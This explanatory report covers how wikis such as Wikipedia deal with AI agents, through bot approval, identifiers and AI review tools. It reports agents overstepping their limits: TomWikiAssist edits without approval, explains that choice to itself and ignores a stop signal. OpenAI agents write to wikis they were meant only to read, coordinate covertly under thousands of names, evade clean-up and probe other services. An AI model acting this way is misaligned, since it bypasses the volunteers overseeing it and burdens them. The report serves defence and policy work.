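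Exclusion is a harder objection to answer. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. A government could refuse credentials to its critics. Adler and colleagues propose alternative issuers and suggest that sites require credentials only for extra functions. They also point out that 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity for online transactions, so a credential that is easier to get might let some of them use services they can't use now. Without credentials, websites overwhelmed by AI agents may demand identity documents, which would be worse for both privacy and access.

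Making credentials optional doesn't completely solve the problem, because people may discount comments from anyone who lacks one. On Wikipedia, the editor who closes a discussion might give less weight to an honest editor who had no way to get a credential. Mistaken bans would also be harder to escape. A strict limit of one account per person would also have to allow new accounts for editors with good reasons to start over, such as escaping harassment.

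In August 2024, Adler and colleagues were still calling for governments and companies to develop and test personhood credentials. They pointed to related projects, including a Person Credential in British Columbia and the European Union's planned digital identity wallets. Worldcoin, a private proof-of-personhood system linked to a cryptocurrency, was already operating. Some governments had restricted its data collection, though some of these restrictions had since ended. Wikipedia doesn't require a credential from its editors.

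If a wiki wanted to try credentials, it could sensibly start with elections for administrators. Every extra account there can add a vote, and the winners gain power over everybody else, as happened on Croatian Wikipedia. People who only wanted to edit articles wouldn't need a credential.

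## Bot approval: making a named operator answerable

Personhood credentials don't show whether a person or an AI agent is making the edits. With bot approval, everyone knows that a program makes the edits, and an editor with a reputation on the site agrees to answer for them.

### How a bot gets permission

Suppose an editor named Dora wants a program to add dates to "citation needed" tags, the notes that mark unsourced claims, so that volunteers can find the oldest ones. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, she creates a separate account with a name such as DoraBot and identifies her own account prominently on the bot's user page. She then posts a public request stating exactly what the bot will do, how often it will run and how fast it will edit. The request should link to discussions that show support for the task, and Dora should have experience with this kind of work.

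The Bot Approvals Group, made up of technically skilled volunteers approved by the community, considers the request. One of its members usually allows a short trial, in which Dora reviews the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes. Anyone can comment. If the trial goes well and the task has consensus, the group approves it and a bureaucrat gives the account the bot flag, which loosens some technical limits.

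DoraBot still shouldn't make more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval. At that rate, it could make 28,800 edits a day, so the policy also asks operators to run all but the most urgent tasks slowly enough for people to review the edits when necessary.

If the bot starts damaging pages, other editors can try the stop button that many operators provide. Some bots check a setting on a wiki page and stop when somebody changes it. If that fails, an administrator can block the account. Editors can also ask the group to re-examine the approval, and the group may revoke it or add conditions. Approval lapses if both the bot and its operator have been inactive for two years.

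Dora is responsible for the bot's edits even if she never saw them, and she has to answer questions about them promptly and civilly. The policy requires her to give her Wikipedia account but not her legal name. An account with years of good work behind it is worth protecting, which gives her a reason to be careful. The approvals group has no authority over operators themselves, so complaints about Dora's own conduct go through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute resolution.

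### Permission for one task

The policy quotes an editor, Headbomb, who compares approval to a driving license. People who drive without one can get into trouble even if they drive well, and people who have one still aren't allowed to speed. Bot approval is narrower than a license, though. DoraBot may only date tags, so Dora will usually need a separate approval if she also wants it to repair broken links.

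Approval is this narrow because nobody decides on each edit once the bot is running. The trial has to substitute for that judgment, and it tests only one kind of edit. A program that dates 100 tags correctly might still correct spelling badly. The policy generally prohibits unsupervised bots from correcting spelling, because their operators can't foresee every special case, such as a misspelling in a quotation. It makes exceptions when the operator can show that there will be no false positives, or when the community has accepted a certain rate of them, as it has for ClueBot NG.

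Even narrow permissions can grow. MalnadachBot, which fixes technical errors in the code of wiki pages, had 13 separately approved tasks. In a February 2023 discussion in Wikipedia's *Village pump (policy)/Archive 179*, the editor ScottyWong questioned whether the bot was following the policy. ScottyWong said that the approver had widened one of the tasks and that millions of edits followed. The discussion concerned cosmetic edits, which change a page's code but nothing that readers see. Each one is harmless, but together they clutter the lists that editors use to follow changes.

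### TomWikiAssist

The AI agent TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026 without approval for any task. It was built on Claude and ran through OpenClaw, software that lets an agent work by itself. It wrote about AI safety and long-term forecasting, including new articles titled "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight". The Wikipedian called "Long Bets" a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert's. Editors at first accepted some of the agent's changes, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026).

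On March 6, patrollers reviewing new articles recognized the writing as AI-generated. ForkLog credits the editor SecretSpectre with noticing the account and contacting it. The agent admitted it was an AI and added a notice to its user page, with a promise to "take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing" of its work. The promise gave little assurance because an agent has no reputation or money to lose by breaking it, which is a good reason for the bot policy to put this responsibility on the operator.

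The agent also admitted it hadn't applied for approval. In its 2026 blog post *What the CrabbyRathbun Post Missed*, it said that approval was slow and that it had decided a user account was different from a bot account. It called this "a plausible interpretation, and also the interpretation that let me keep editing". The interpretation was wrong because the policy covers automated editing from any account. A language model's explanation of its earlier choices isn't reliable evidence of how it made them, but the episode shows the danger of letting an agent decide whether it needs permission. Dora would have had to make that decision herself and sign the request.

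An editor posted the string that triggers Claude's safety stop, and the agent stopped responding. Lebleu, who would later propose the March guideline against AI text, then blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

Blocked users can normally still edit their own talk pages. Less than a week later, Lebleu asked the agent on its talk page what it had been trying to do and whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. It replied and volunteered what it said was its operator's full name. Wikipedia forbids editors from revealing one another's identities, and nobody could tell whether the agent had given the right name. If the operator had linked a Wikipedia account, as Dora did, editors could have contacted him without learning who he was.

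An editor posted the stop string again, but this time the agent kept going. It complained on its talk page that the editor had called it a "clanker", a derogatory word for a robot, and that the string interfered with its participation in a discussion. It also described the requests for its operator's identity as an attack on a private individual, although it had just named him. The block kept it from using the administrators' noticeboard, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing the complaint there. An administrator then removed its access to the talk page.

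In its blog post *The Interrogation* (2026), TomWikiAssist accepted the block as fair but criticized the editors who had questioned it, without mentioning its own complaint against one of them. Elsewhere, it claimed to have been editing "for weeks" before anyone flagged it, which doesn't fit The Wikipedian's dates.

The operator, Bryan Jacobs, is the chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent. He told 404 Media that he thought important subjects were missing from Wikipedia and that the agent "could probably do a decent job" of adding them, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). He called the ban an overreaction and objected to the stop string and to editors' efforts to identify him. In another interview, excerpted in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), he said he was "surprised how upset some people got".

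According to the agent, Jacobs wouldn't have stopped it from editing without approval, because he thinks Wikipedia should judge accounts by the quality of their edits. He has a point, since the agent cited sources and its talk page contained more questions about the agent than about its articles. But volunteers are short of time to judge quality, and a bot operator does some of that work before and during the trial. By the agent's account, Jacobs reviewed nothing before publication and learned about the edits when everyone else did, so volunteers had to do all of the checking.

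Wikipedia's bot policy already makes the operator responsible for an agent's edits, whether or not he chose the articles. Approving the agent is harder, because no one can test a task like "write about whatever seems to be missing" in a trial. The agent was therefore only half right when it concluded that it was "not quite a bot" and "not quite a person", and that Wikipedia's policies had no place for it.

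### A block and a stop signal

According to the Wikipedian, the stop string worked until the operator apparently changed the agent's code. But the agent wrote that the string didn't affect its responses, and Gizmodo also reports that it failed. Both versions could be true if the agent was describing itself after the change. The agent may also have first gone silent for a reason other than the string.

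A stop string works only if the agent reads the page, runs on the right company's model and has an operator who hasn't filtered the string out. A vandal could also paste the string into an article to stop a helpful agent from repairing it.

A block works whether or not the agent cooperates, because Wikipedia's servers check that an account is allowed to edit before they save its changes. For the same reason, revoking talk page access ended the complaints on Wikipedia when the stop string couldn't. A site that expects AI agents should be able to stop them by refusing their actions, and should treat signals that work only if the agent obeys them as a convenience.

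A stop button is still a useful convenience because it can halt one faulty task while the bot's other tasks continue. An operator who wants to keep the bot's approval has a reason to make the button work. The bot policy asks editors to try the button first, and to request a block if there is no button or the problem is urgent.

Blocking an account does much less to stop the same agent from editing under another one. HermeneuticMind, the suspected agent that editors reported on March 19, was less cooperative than TomWikiAssist and never answered for its edits. When an administrator blocked it, no operator's account was linked to it, so editors had nobody to ask whether the agent was also editing under other names.

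The policy recommends an indefinite soft block for suspected unapproved bots, which stops the account but lets the person behind it open another. This is reasonable for a programmer who didn't know the rules and can come back to apply for approval, but an operator who doesn't intend to apply can start again just as easily.

### The dispute over "bot-like editing"

Editors began discussing AI agents in mid-February 2026, before TomWikiAssist appeared, in a thread that drew more than 140 comments. Some argued that Wikipedia needed no new rule because the bot policy already covered "bot-like editing", whatever technology produced it. Others replied that the existing rule was about speed and volume, and an AI agent can edit as slowly as a person.

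The policy's wording, in a version from May 2024, supports the second group. The section on bot-like editing covers high-speed or large-scale edits that go against consensus or contain errors an attentive person wouldn't make. It doesn't cover an agent that adds two well-formatted paragraphs a day, even if one of them is false. TomWikiAssist seems to have been a borderline case, since The Wikipedian found that it had matched human pace and volume, while the agent wrote that it had been "editing at scale".

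But the approval requirement has no minimum speed. It applies to any bot that makes logged actions, even an agent that makes one edit a week, and it was the rule that Lebleu enforced. An administrator can apply it only with good reason to think that an account is automated. The section on bot-like editing doesn't require this, because it applies whether a person or a program made the edits, but a slow, undeclared agent escapes that section.

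Editors could drop speed and volume from the section on bot-like editing, but the section would then cover anyone who edits carelessly, which other rules already address. One participant in the thread saw no practical difference between handling an AI agent and handling a human pretending to be one. That is true when the edits alone justify a block, but less true when an agent's edits look fine one at a time, because editors would want to know how many other accounts its operator runs.

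### Approving an agent whose behavior can change

A trial is useful because DoraBot will run the same code next year unless Dora changes it. An AI agent with a broad assignment might add a reference today and rewrite a biography tomorrow. Its behavior may also change when the provider updates the model, even if the operator changes nothing.

Trials are also weaker evidence than they seem. If 50 edits contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 flawless edits to bring that limit down to 1%. A reviewer who needs ten seconds to check a date on a tag can check 300 edits in 50 minutes, but checking 300 paragraphs against their sources, at ten minutes each, takes 50 hours. Even then, reviewers learn little about other kinds of edits.

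Wikipedia could adapt its approval process in three ways:

| Approach | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | The agent may make only one kind of edit | Volunteers lose much of what a flexible agent could do |
| Fresh trials | Approval pauses when the model changes, until the agent passes again | Reviewers have to repeat their work, and may not learn of the change |
| Graduated permissions | The agent starts with suggestions and earns the right to make more edits | An operator can build up trust with easy edits |

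Narrow tasks are the most dependable because volunteers can enforce their limits without trusting the agent. An edit filter could reject anything from DoraBot's account except a date added to a tag. An instruction to add only dates wouldn't guarantee this, since the agent may misread it and the operator may change it. Narrow tasks also fit the March guideline, because an agent that looks for broken links doesn't have to write article text.

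Wikipedia has some precedent for fresh trials. Operators of bots with administrator powers must monitor them closely after code updates, and any bot operator should discuss larger changes before making them. Replacing an agent's model should count as a larger change, even if the task description stays the same. But if 100 agents each needed 50 hours of review, every update would take 5,000 hours of volunteers' time. Narrow tasks make retesting more practical. Reviewers would also need to check random edits after the trial, because an agent that can tell it is on trial may behave better during the trial than afterward.

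Graduated permissions work better for volume than for scope. An agent that has correctly reported 1,000 broken links has earned a higher daily limit for reporting links, but it hasn't shown that it can summarize a lawsuit. If its operator runs several agents, the limits should apply to all of them together, because otherwise the operator could get around the limits by adding accounts.

### Identifiers for agents

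When several people can direct the same bot, Wikipedia's bot policy requires the bot to disclose publicly which user requested each edit, typically in the edit summary, and to verify that user's identity in a way that is hard to fake. Researchers have proposed extending this kind of identification to AI agents across the internet.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes identifiers for individual running copies of AI systems. People and programs dealing with a copy could check its identifier, which could lead to further information, such as a record of past incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and colleagues, discusses tying an agent's actions to the legal identity of a person or company, so that someone can be held accountable for them.

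On Wikipedia, an identifier attached to an edit could show which operator and model version produced it. Investigators would no longer have to infer from page choices and timing that ten accounts had the same operator, and the approvals group would know when a model had changed. The identifier could point to the operator's Wikipedia account instead of a legal name, which would protect editors who have reason to fear their governments.

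Software's usual way of identifying itself on the web is far less reliable. Programs send a short text called a user agent with each request, and a program's developer can put anything in it. Wandering Thoughts, a technology blog hosted at the University of Toronto, blocks visitors whose user agent is on a public list of AI crawlers. This stops programs that identify themselves accurately, but a program can get past the list by sending an ordinary browser's user agent.

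Cryptographic signatures would make identities harder to fake. In 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, took up work on a method called Web Bot Auth. An operator publishes a public key, and its agent signs each request with the matching private key. A website can then confirm that the request came from whoever holds that key. This would stop one agent from impersonating another company's agent, but it wouldn't show that an edit was accurate or that the operator had disclosed a client.

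Signatures also wouldn't reveal an agent that doesn't sign. Wikipedia can't treat every unsigned edit as suspicious, because people editing in a browser don't sign theirs. It could require signatures from software that uses its programming interface, but many volunteers' own editing tools would then need them too. An unregistered agent could also avoid the requirement by controlling an ordinary browser.

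Operators also have little to gain from registering under the current rules. ForkLog reports Lebleu's concern that TomWikiAssist was open about being an agent, but others have a reason to hide because disclosure leads to a ban. A well-known company behind an agent doesn't guarantee registration either. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Wikimedia found OpenAI's agents had made unauthorized edits to its wikis.

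Wikipedia could encourage operators to register by offering approved agents higher limits and contacting their operators about minor mistakes before blocking the agents. This might attract people like Jacobs, who wanted to add missing articles, if Wikipedia had suitable work for their agents. Someone who runs 50 accounts to protect a client's reputation would still not register, because doing so would reveal that one person runs them all.

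## AI agents on wikis in 2026: what happened

Bot approval works when an operator knows which site a program will edit and asks that site's community first. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents edited several small wikis without anyone asking those communities, apparently because nobody at the company had meant the agents to edit anything. The best-documented case is DseWiki, where one moderator tried to clean up by hand. The Wikimedia Foundation later searched its own sites and found that agents had edited them too, though far less.

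### A nearly dormant wiki

DseWiki is short for DeutschesSoftwareEntwicklerWiki, or "German software developers' wiki". It belongs to Helmut Leitner of Graz, Austria, who hosts a group of wikis (Cornelißen, 2026, *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*), though news reports called it a German website. It dates from 2001 and let anyone edit, but *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (von Arx et al., 2026) counts only 20 edits in the decade before the agents arrived.

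Von Arx and colleagues, who uncovered the episode, think that OpenAI had given the agents a timed research exercise, though they couldn't tell whether it was part of training or testing. Each agent had to look up a series of figures, usually five, such as wages in US census data. It had plenty of time for the first question but sometimes less than 20 seconds for a later one. Some agents got the same questions as earlier agents, so an answer left on a wiki could save the next agent the search. OpenAI had intended the agents to read the web without writing to it.

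The agents used DseWiki's pages as a notice board for one another, and for the moderator the result was much the same as spam. Still, this behavior doesn't quite match any of Wikipedia's usual problems. The agents weren't trying to damage the wiki or change what readers learned from its articles, and they didn't use their many names to fake support in a discussion.

The researchers' timeline and a summary by Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, give these dates:

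| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Agents first try to edit a public wiki |
| May 24 | Agents make their first successful edit to DseWiki |
| June 2 | A moderator notices the edits and cleans up |
| June 16 | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| June 21 | Network addresses linked to OpenAI first visit the wiki |
| June 22 | The edits abruptly stop |
| July 1–2 | Agents make a last batch of edits |
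| September 4 | The researchers and Reuters publish, and Leitner ends open editing |

Reports differ on how long the episode lasted, mostly because they start counting at different points. Fortune gives roughly two months, which is close to the 53 days from the first attempt on any wiki to the last edit. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives six weeks, which fits the 40 days from the first edit on DseWiki. The activity was uneven over that time, with 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, an average of more than one a minute.

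*OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the discovery to late August, when outsiders worked out what had happened. The moderator had seen the edits almost three months earlier but had no obvious way of knowing where they came from.

### Reconciling the counts

Published totals for the edits range from about 13,000 to 18,000. Most of them count different things:

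| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About 18,000 posts | All six wikis the researchers examined, May 11 to July 2 |
| About 17,000 edits | The researchers' estimate for DseWiki alone |
| More than 15,000 edits | Reuters' count for DseWiki |
| 14,666 edits | The dataset the researchers published |
| 13,403 edits | The part of that dataset from DseWiki |

The figure of 17,000 comes from eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, and Cornelißen distinguishes between most of the other figures. The researchers found some of the 18,000 posts outside DseWiki, although Ars Technica attributes all of them to that wiki.

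Both of the researchers' totals include roughly 1,000 edits to the other wikis, so nearly all of the difference is in the DseWiki count. Gaps in DseWiki's records may explain some of it, because the wiki keeps every edit longer than 64 characters but not necessarily shorter ones, and the researchers couldn't recover a few deleted pages. These gaps probably don't explain a difference of more than 3,000 edits. The figure of 14,666 is the most useful for further analysis because anyone can download the edits and count them.

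Ars Technica reports that the agents used 3,700 different names, which they chose themselves, or roughly four or five edits per name, depending on which total is right. The number of agents can't be worked out from this, since one agent could use several names and several agents could share one. With so few edits per name, Wikipedia's four-step warnings would have worked poorly, because many names would have been used for the last time before a patroller had finished the warnings.

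The agents also created about 4,584 pages, according to Cornelißen. DseWiki's front page lists its size as 2,640 pages, so in a few weeks the agents produced about 1.7 times as many pages as people had created in 25 years.

### One moderator with a delete button

A moderator spent weeks deleting the agents' pages by hand every evening. Cornelißen reports that at the peak the agents added about 400 pages a day and the moderator removed about 100, so the backlog grew by about 300 a day. A week at that rate would leave about 2,100 pages, which would take the moderator another three weeks to delete even if the agents stopped.

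Cornelißen doesn't date the peak, but it was probably in the week starting June 16, when the number of edits jumped. The agents can't have created 400 pages a day for the whole episode, because they would have reached the total of 4,584 in less than 12 days, and the researchers recorded edits on 28 days. If all the new pages were on DseWiki, the agents created an average of 164 on each of those 28 days, still more than the moderator deleted a day at the peak.

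The agents also noticed the clean-up and adapted to it, which made the moderator's work less effective.

The front page was easier to defend. Cornelißen counts nine occasions when agents replaced it with lists of links, and each time somebody restored it. Ciffolilli believed that such easy repairs would protect open encyclopedias. They don't work against hundreds of new pages, because a person has to delete the pages one at a time and an agent can make another in seconds.

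DseWiki shows that agents can overwhelm a small site's moderator even when their bad edits are easy to recognize. Nobody had to open a source to see that notes in English about American wage statistics didn't belong on a German programming wiki. On Wikipedia, the greater worry is a fluent falsehood that takes a patroller ten minutes to check.

A cruder defense, blocking edits from Microsoft Azure, might have worked better. eSecurity Planet reports that 98.5% of the suspected agent edits on DseWiki came from addresses belonging to Azure, a cloud computing service. Blocking those addresses would have stopped nearly all of the recorded activity until the agents found another route. The risk to innocent editors would have been tiny, since people made only about two edits a year. This is much easier to see afterwards, with the whole dataset available. A busy wiki would also have to check who else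 was using the same addresses before it blocked them.

Leitner eventually chose a stricter measure, which ended 25 years of open editing. On the morning of September 4, he posted a notice on the front page saying that agents had been very active on the wiki in recent months and that anyone who wanted to edit would now need a password from him.

By giving out passwords, Leitner acts as the kind of identity authority that Douceur thought necessary against Sybil attacks. One person can do this for a wiki that gets two edits a year, and perhaps knows everyone who asks. English Wikipedia has far too many newcomers for anyone to do the same, and it would lose many of them if they had to apply. Even on DseWiki, the passwords have not been tested against these agents, because Leitner introduced them nine weeks after the last recorded edit.

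### How outsiders pieced it together

In July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Von Arx and colleagues, who work with a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective, then searched the public web for traces of other agents. They asked Kimi K3, a language model that OpenAI didn't make, what kinds of websites to search, and its suggestions included old wikis.

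The researchers used DseWiki's public edit history to rebuild pages that the moderator had deleted. They removed personal information and published the result for anyone to search. They kept the moderator's deletions in the data, so outsiders can study the clean-up as well as the edits. Willison turned the data into a database within hours of its release. Nobody outside the site could have rebuilt this record from an ordinary web server's logs, because those would have been private.

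The history contains only what the agents posted. The agents' reasoning is in OpenAI's records, and the researchers expect it would be much better evidence of what the agents were trying to do. Without it, the researchers can describe the behavior in detail but have to guess at some of the motives.

The agents were also unusually easy to identify. Some signed with names such as "OpenAIResearcher". A prankster could use such a name too, and the Azure addresses only show that somebody rented Microsoft's computers. But the researchers also found related traffic from a service that OpenAI uses to fetch web pages for ChatGPT, and visits from other addresses linked to the company. These clues are fairly independent, so together they made a good case that the agents were OpenAI's even before the company confirmed it.

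The agents on DseWiki needed other agents to find their notes, which may be why they used recognizable names and page titles. An operator who runs accounts to protect a client's reputation would avoid both, so future investigators shouldn't expect as many clues. Cases like this one are the easiest to discover, so the known cases probably make AI agents look more conspicuous than they usually are.

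### What OpenAI knew and disclosed

The agents had edited on 26 of the previous 30 days when they stopped on June 22. The first visits that the researchers traced to OpenAI had come one day earlier, and Von Arx and colleagues infer that the company probably intervened. The timing supports this, but the exercise might have ended on its own that day. The agents also returned briefly on July 1 and 2, on a different topic according to Willison, so if OpenAI did intervene, it hadn't closed off every way for its agents to edit the wiki.

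The visits peaked later, on June 26, when they came from 33 addresses linked to OpenAI. That day accounts for 30% of the activity the researchers attribute to the company's staff. This looks more like people examining what had happened than stopping it.

The agents stopped editing DseWiki twenty days after the first clean-up, and there is no sign that the moderator made them stop. The moderator faced thousands of invented names and had no operator to contact, as there would have been for an approved bot on Wikipedia.

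OpenAI didn't make the episode public. On August 26, OpenAI and METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published their final reports on the Hugging Face attack, and neither explicitly mentioned the wiki. They may have left it out because a different group of agents attacked Hugging Face, as Von Arx and colleagues believe. But a report on DseWiki could have prompted other small sites to check their histories, and none appeared until outsiders published one nine days later.

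Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a passage that Willison quotes, that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted a wider inquiry and met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". Willison noted that this denial covers the lawyers but not the other colleagues, and doesn't explain the silence. He was also puzzled that any company would try to hide something that was on public websites.

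After the reports, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used the wiki. It announced a broader review of its agents' activity and began work on a framework for reporting misalignment. It didn't directly answer questions about how many sites were involved or why it had waited. Fortune reported that Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who has campaigned on AI regulation, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union. He also asked whether the case showed that disclosure rules should be mandatory.

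A mandatory rule would have helped DseWiki only if it required the company to notify the affected site quickly. With a notice on June 21, the moderator could have known who was responsible and whom to contact. A public report in September was useful mainly to others.

### The other sites

The six wikis in the researchers' count included three others on Leitner's installation, so one volunteer's server hosted most of the known activity. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how other volunteers began finding more sites within hours of the report. By September 9, the number of additional sites had reached at least 12, according to Fortune (2026).

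One was a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. Agents made close to 30 edits there between May and July, leaving links to help one another with their tasks. This is a very different problem from the one on DseWiki. No speed limit would catch a few edits a week, and one person could delete them all in a few minutes. But someone has to notice them first, and a teacher may not check an old class project over the summer.

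Agents also left more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites while working together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. They requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. Those requests put their searches for crime data into a log that anybody could read. The log also included one user's access key, which harmed a bystander by making the key public. No wiki patroller would have seen any of this, because none of it involved editing an article.

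### What the Wikimedia Foundation found

The reports about DseWiki and other sites led the Wikimedia Foundation to check its own sites. It published the results on October 5 in a statement by Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer. The Foundation "believes" OpenAI operated the agents behind the activity. OpenAI didn't respond when Greig asked for comment.

The agents had made unapproved edits to Wikimedia's wikis, and the Foundation released a list of the edits. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation as saying that the edits didn't appear on pages "with visibility to general readers" and that "almost all of them were testing". Muncaster adds that the tests took place in sandboxes, which are wiki areas set aside for practice. The exceptions were changes to a citation tool's settings, and the Foundation considered these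 changes potentially malicious.

Agents also tried and failed to compromise Etherpad, a note-taking service that the Foundation hosts. Others used it to keep notes about their tasks. The trouble on DseWiki began the same way, but the notes on Etherpad "did not appear to turn into coordination". The Foundation found no evidence that agents had coordinated anywhere on its sites or obtained private data.

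The agents caused the most strain by reading. They crawled millions of pages, made millions of automated requests, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the service that searches the Wikidata database. The Foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May. Wikipedia's defenses against bad edits don't stop such traffic, because agents can read without an account or with a blocked one. The Foundation's engineers have to set any limits on traffic, and those limits could shut out researchers and volunteers' tools that use the same services.

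These findings are reassuring about what OpenAI's agents did to Wikipedia's articles, but they provide little evidence about how well its patrollers would cope. When an agent is testing whether it can save a page in a sandbox, no editor checks whether a source supports its sentences. DseWiki doesn't provide that evidence, because its agents weren't trying to mislead readers either, and it had none of the filters, scoring models and patrollers that check edits to Wikipedia. Of the year's confirmed cases, TomWikiAssist came closest to a real test because it wrote articles for people to read, but it was a single agent that admitted it was an AI.

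The Foundation's search also concentrated on agents run by OpenAI. Agents run by other companies, or by someone with an open-weight model and a rented home internet connection, could have edited during the same months without appearing on the list. The Foundation has its own security staff and already knew which company to look for, but Deckelmann was still concerned about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". She wants AI companies to make their agents easy for nonprofit sites to identify, so that each site can decide how to deal with them. Owners of small wikis would benefit most, because they have no staff to investigate and no reason to suspect one company over another.

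## Using AI to review AI, and carrying these tools beyond the encyclopedia

AI agents can write edits much faster than volunteers can check them. An AI reviewer is also fast, so it might let checking keep up with editing again, depending on how often it is wrong and how much of its work people have to repeat.

Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales would give AI only a supporting role. Kitson (2026), in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, reports what Wales told the news agency AFP that June. Wales said that newer models invent facts less often but that the problem is still "very, very bad", and that Wikipedia wouldn't let AI edit directly "because you can't really trust it enough". He thought agents could alert editors to niche news that they would otherwise miss. Wales was talking about news, not about checking edits, but the same arrangement suits review: software points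 out a possible problem and an editor decides. (Wikipedia does let ClueBot NG revert vandalism by itself, but that bot has a narrow task and a measured error rate.)

### Comparing claims with sources

An AI reviewer is most useful for opening the cited sources, which takes patrollers a lot of time. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks* describes a prototype from early 2026. The software finds a newly added citation, extracts the sentence it is meant to support, downloads the source and uses a language model to check whether the source supports the sentence.

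Many checks fail before the model reads anything. A Foundation researcher tried the method on 300 edits made to English Wikipedia in December 2025. About 10% of citations were unusable, mostly because they had no web address, as with many books. About 25% of websites blocked the download, and roughly another 10% returned a page without the relevant text, for instance because of a paywall. The software therefore couldn't check almost half of the citations. An agent that cites only printed books would escape the check, and editors can't treat such citations as suspicious, because books are often the best sources.

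Deciding what counts as support is also hard. The researcher counted four claims in a sampled sentence that described Soundgarden as among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label, when it signed with A&M Records in 1989. A source might confirm three of them. Of the first 51 sentences checked, all by editors with fewer than ten edits, the sources fully supported about 30%, partly supported 25% and didn't support 25%. The rest cited pages that were broken, behind a paywall or not in English. A strict reviewer would object to half of these newcomers' citations, often over a minor detail.

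A volunteer who builds source-checking tools compared several models and reports in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim* that Claude did best, with a true negative rate of about 70% and less than 15% false positives. These figures would add up to 100% if they described the same citations, so the volunteer most likely means that Claude caught about 70% of the bad citations and wrongly flagged less than 15% of the good ones.

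On that reading, we can estimate how much work the tool would save. Editors using the visual editor made 78,460 edits that added a citation to English Wikipedia in December 2025, and the software could check about 40,000 of them. Suppose that each edit adds one citation, a tenth of the citations are bad and a person needs ten minutes to check one:

| Method | Citations people check | Hours per month | Bad citations found |
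|---|---|---|---|
| People check everything | 40,000 | 6,700 | 4,000 |
| People check what the AI flags | 8,200 | 1,400 | 2,800 |

The AI reviewer would cut reviewing time by about 80% but miss 30% of the bad citations. Only about a third of its flags would be right, which is acceptable for a list that people check but not for automatic reverts. Volunteers' time would still be a limit, because if agents added ten times as many citations, volunteers would have ten times as many flags to check.

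Applying the tool to existing articles would produce far more flags. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) found that about 27% of the claims in the main text of articles had no support in the cited sources that software could retrieve. Other sources may support some of these claims, but an AI agent's unsupported sentence would be hard to pick out among so many.

Other tools do narrower jobs. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) presents models for ten language editions that identify statements that need a citation. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes software that looks up a reference in scholarly databases and compares the details. The software correctly sorted 88.9% of physics references into three categories: exact, slightly wrong, and seriously wrong or invented. This check would catch a made-up paper, but not a real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing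 it.

An AI reviewer can also compare articles with one another. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a tool called CLAIRE that searches Wikipedia for passages contradicting a given statement. For example, a French nobleman received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article dated the title's creation 23 years earlier. Eight experienced editors each spent half an hour looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE, and half an hour on another article with any other tools they liked. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. The researchers had picked articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the gain on ordinary articles may be smaller.

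CLAIRE also flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of the flags. An editor can quickly dismiss a false alarm when the tool shows both passages. Unlike a source checker, CLAIRE doesn't need to open the cited book, but it can't catch a falsehood on a subject that no other article mentions.

### Ranking edits and linking accounts

Language models can also rank edits for patrollers. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gave a language-model system a policy on vandalism and tested it on 100 edits, half of them vandalism. The system classified 90% correctly without training on the task. This could help small wikis that have no trained model. But the edits came from a 2010 collection, and the result doesn't show whether the system would notice a fluent sentence with a misleading citation.

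The evidence on whether language models can link accounts belonging to the same person is mixed. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), a language-model system set so that 99% of its matches were right found 45.1% of the true matches between LinkedIn profiles and accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. An earlier method found 0.1%. The language-model system found only 2.8% of the matches for Reddit users who posted in different film forums.

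Wikipedia is probably closer to the harder test, because editors write about their subjects rather than their own careers. Raszewski and De Kock also note that software for recognizing authors struggles with short texts and with people trying to evade it. A tool that can link accounts to real names would need privacy restrictions at least as strict as CheckUser's.

### When every reviewer misses the same edit

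A wiki could use several AI reviewers so that each catches what the others miss. If three reviewers each miss 20% of bad edits, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss 0.8% of bad edits (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

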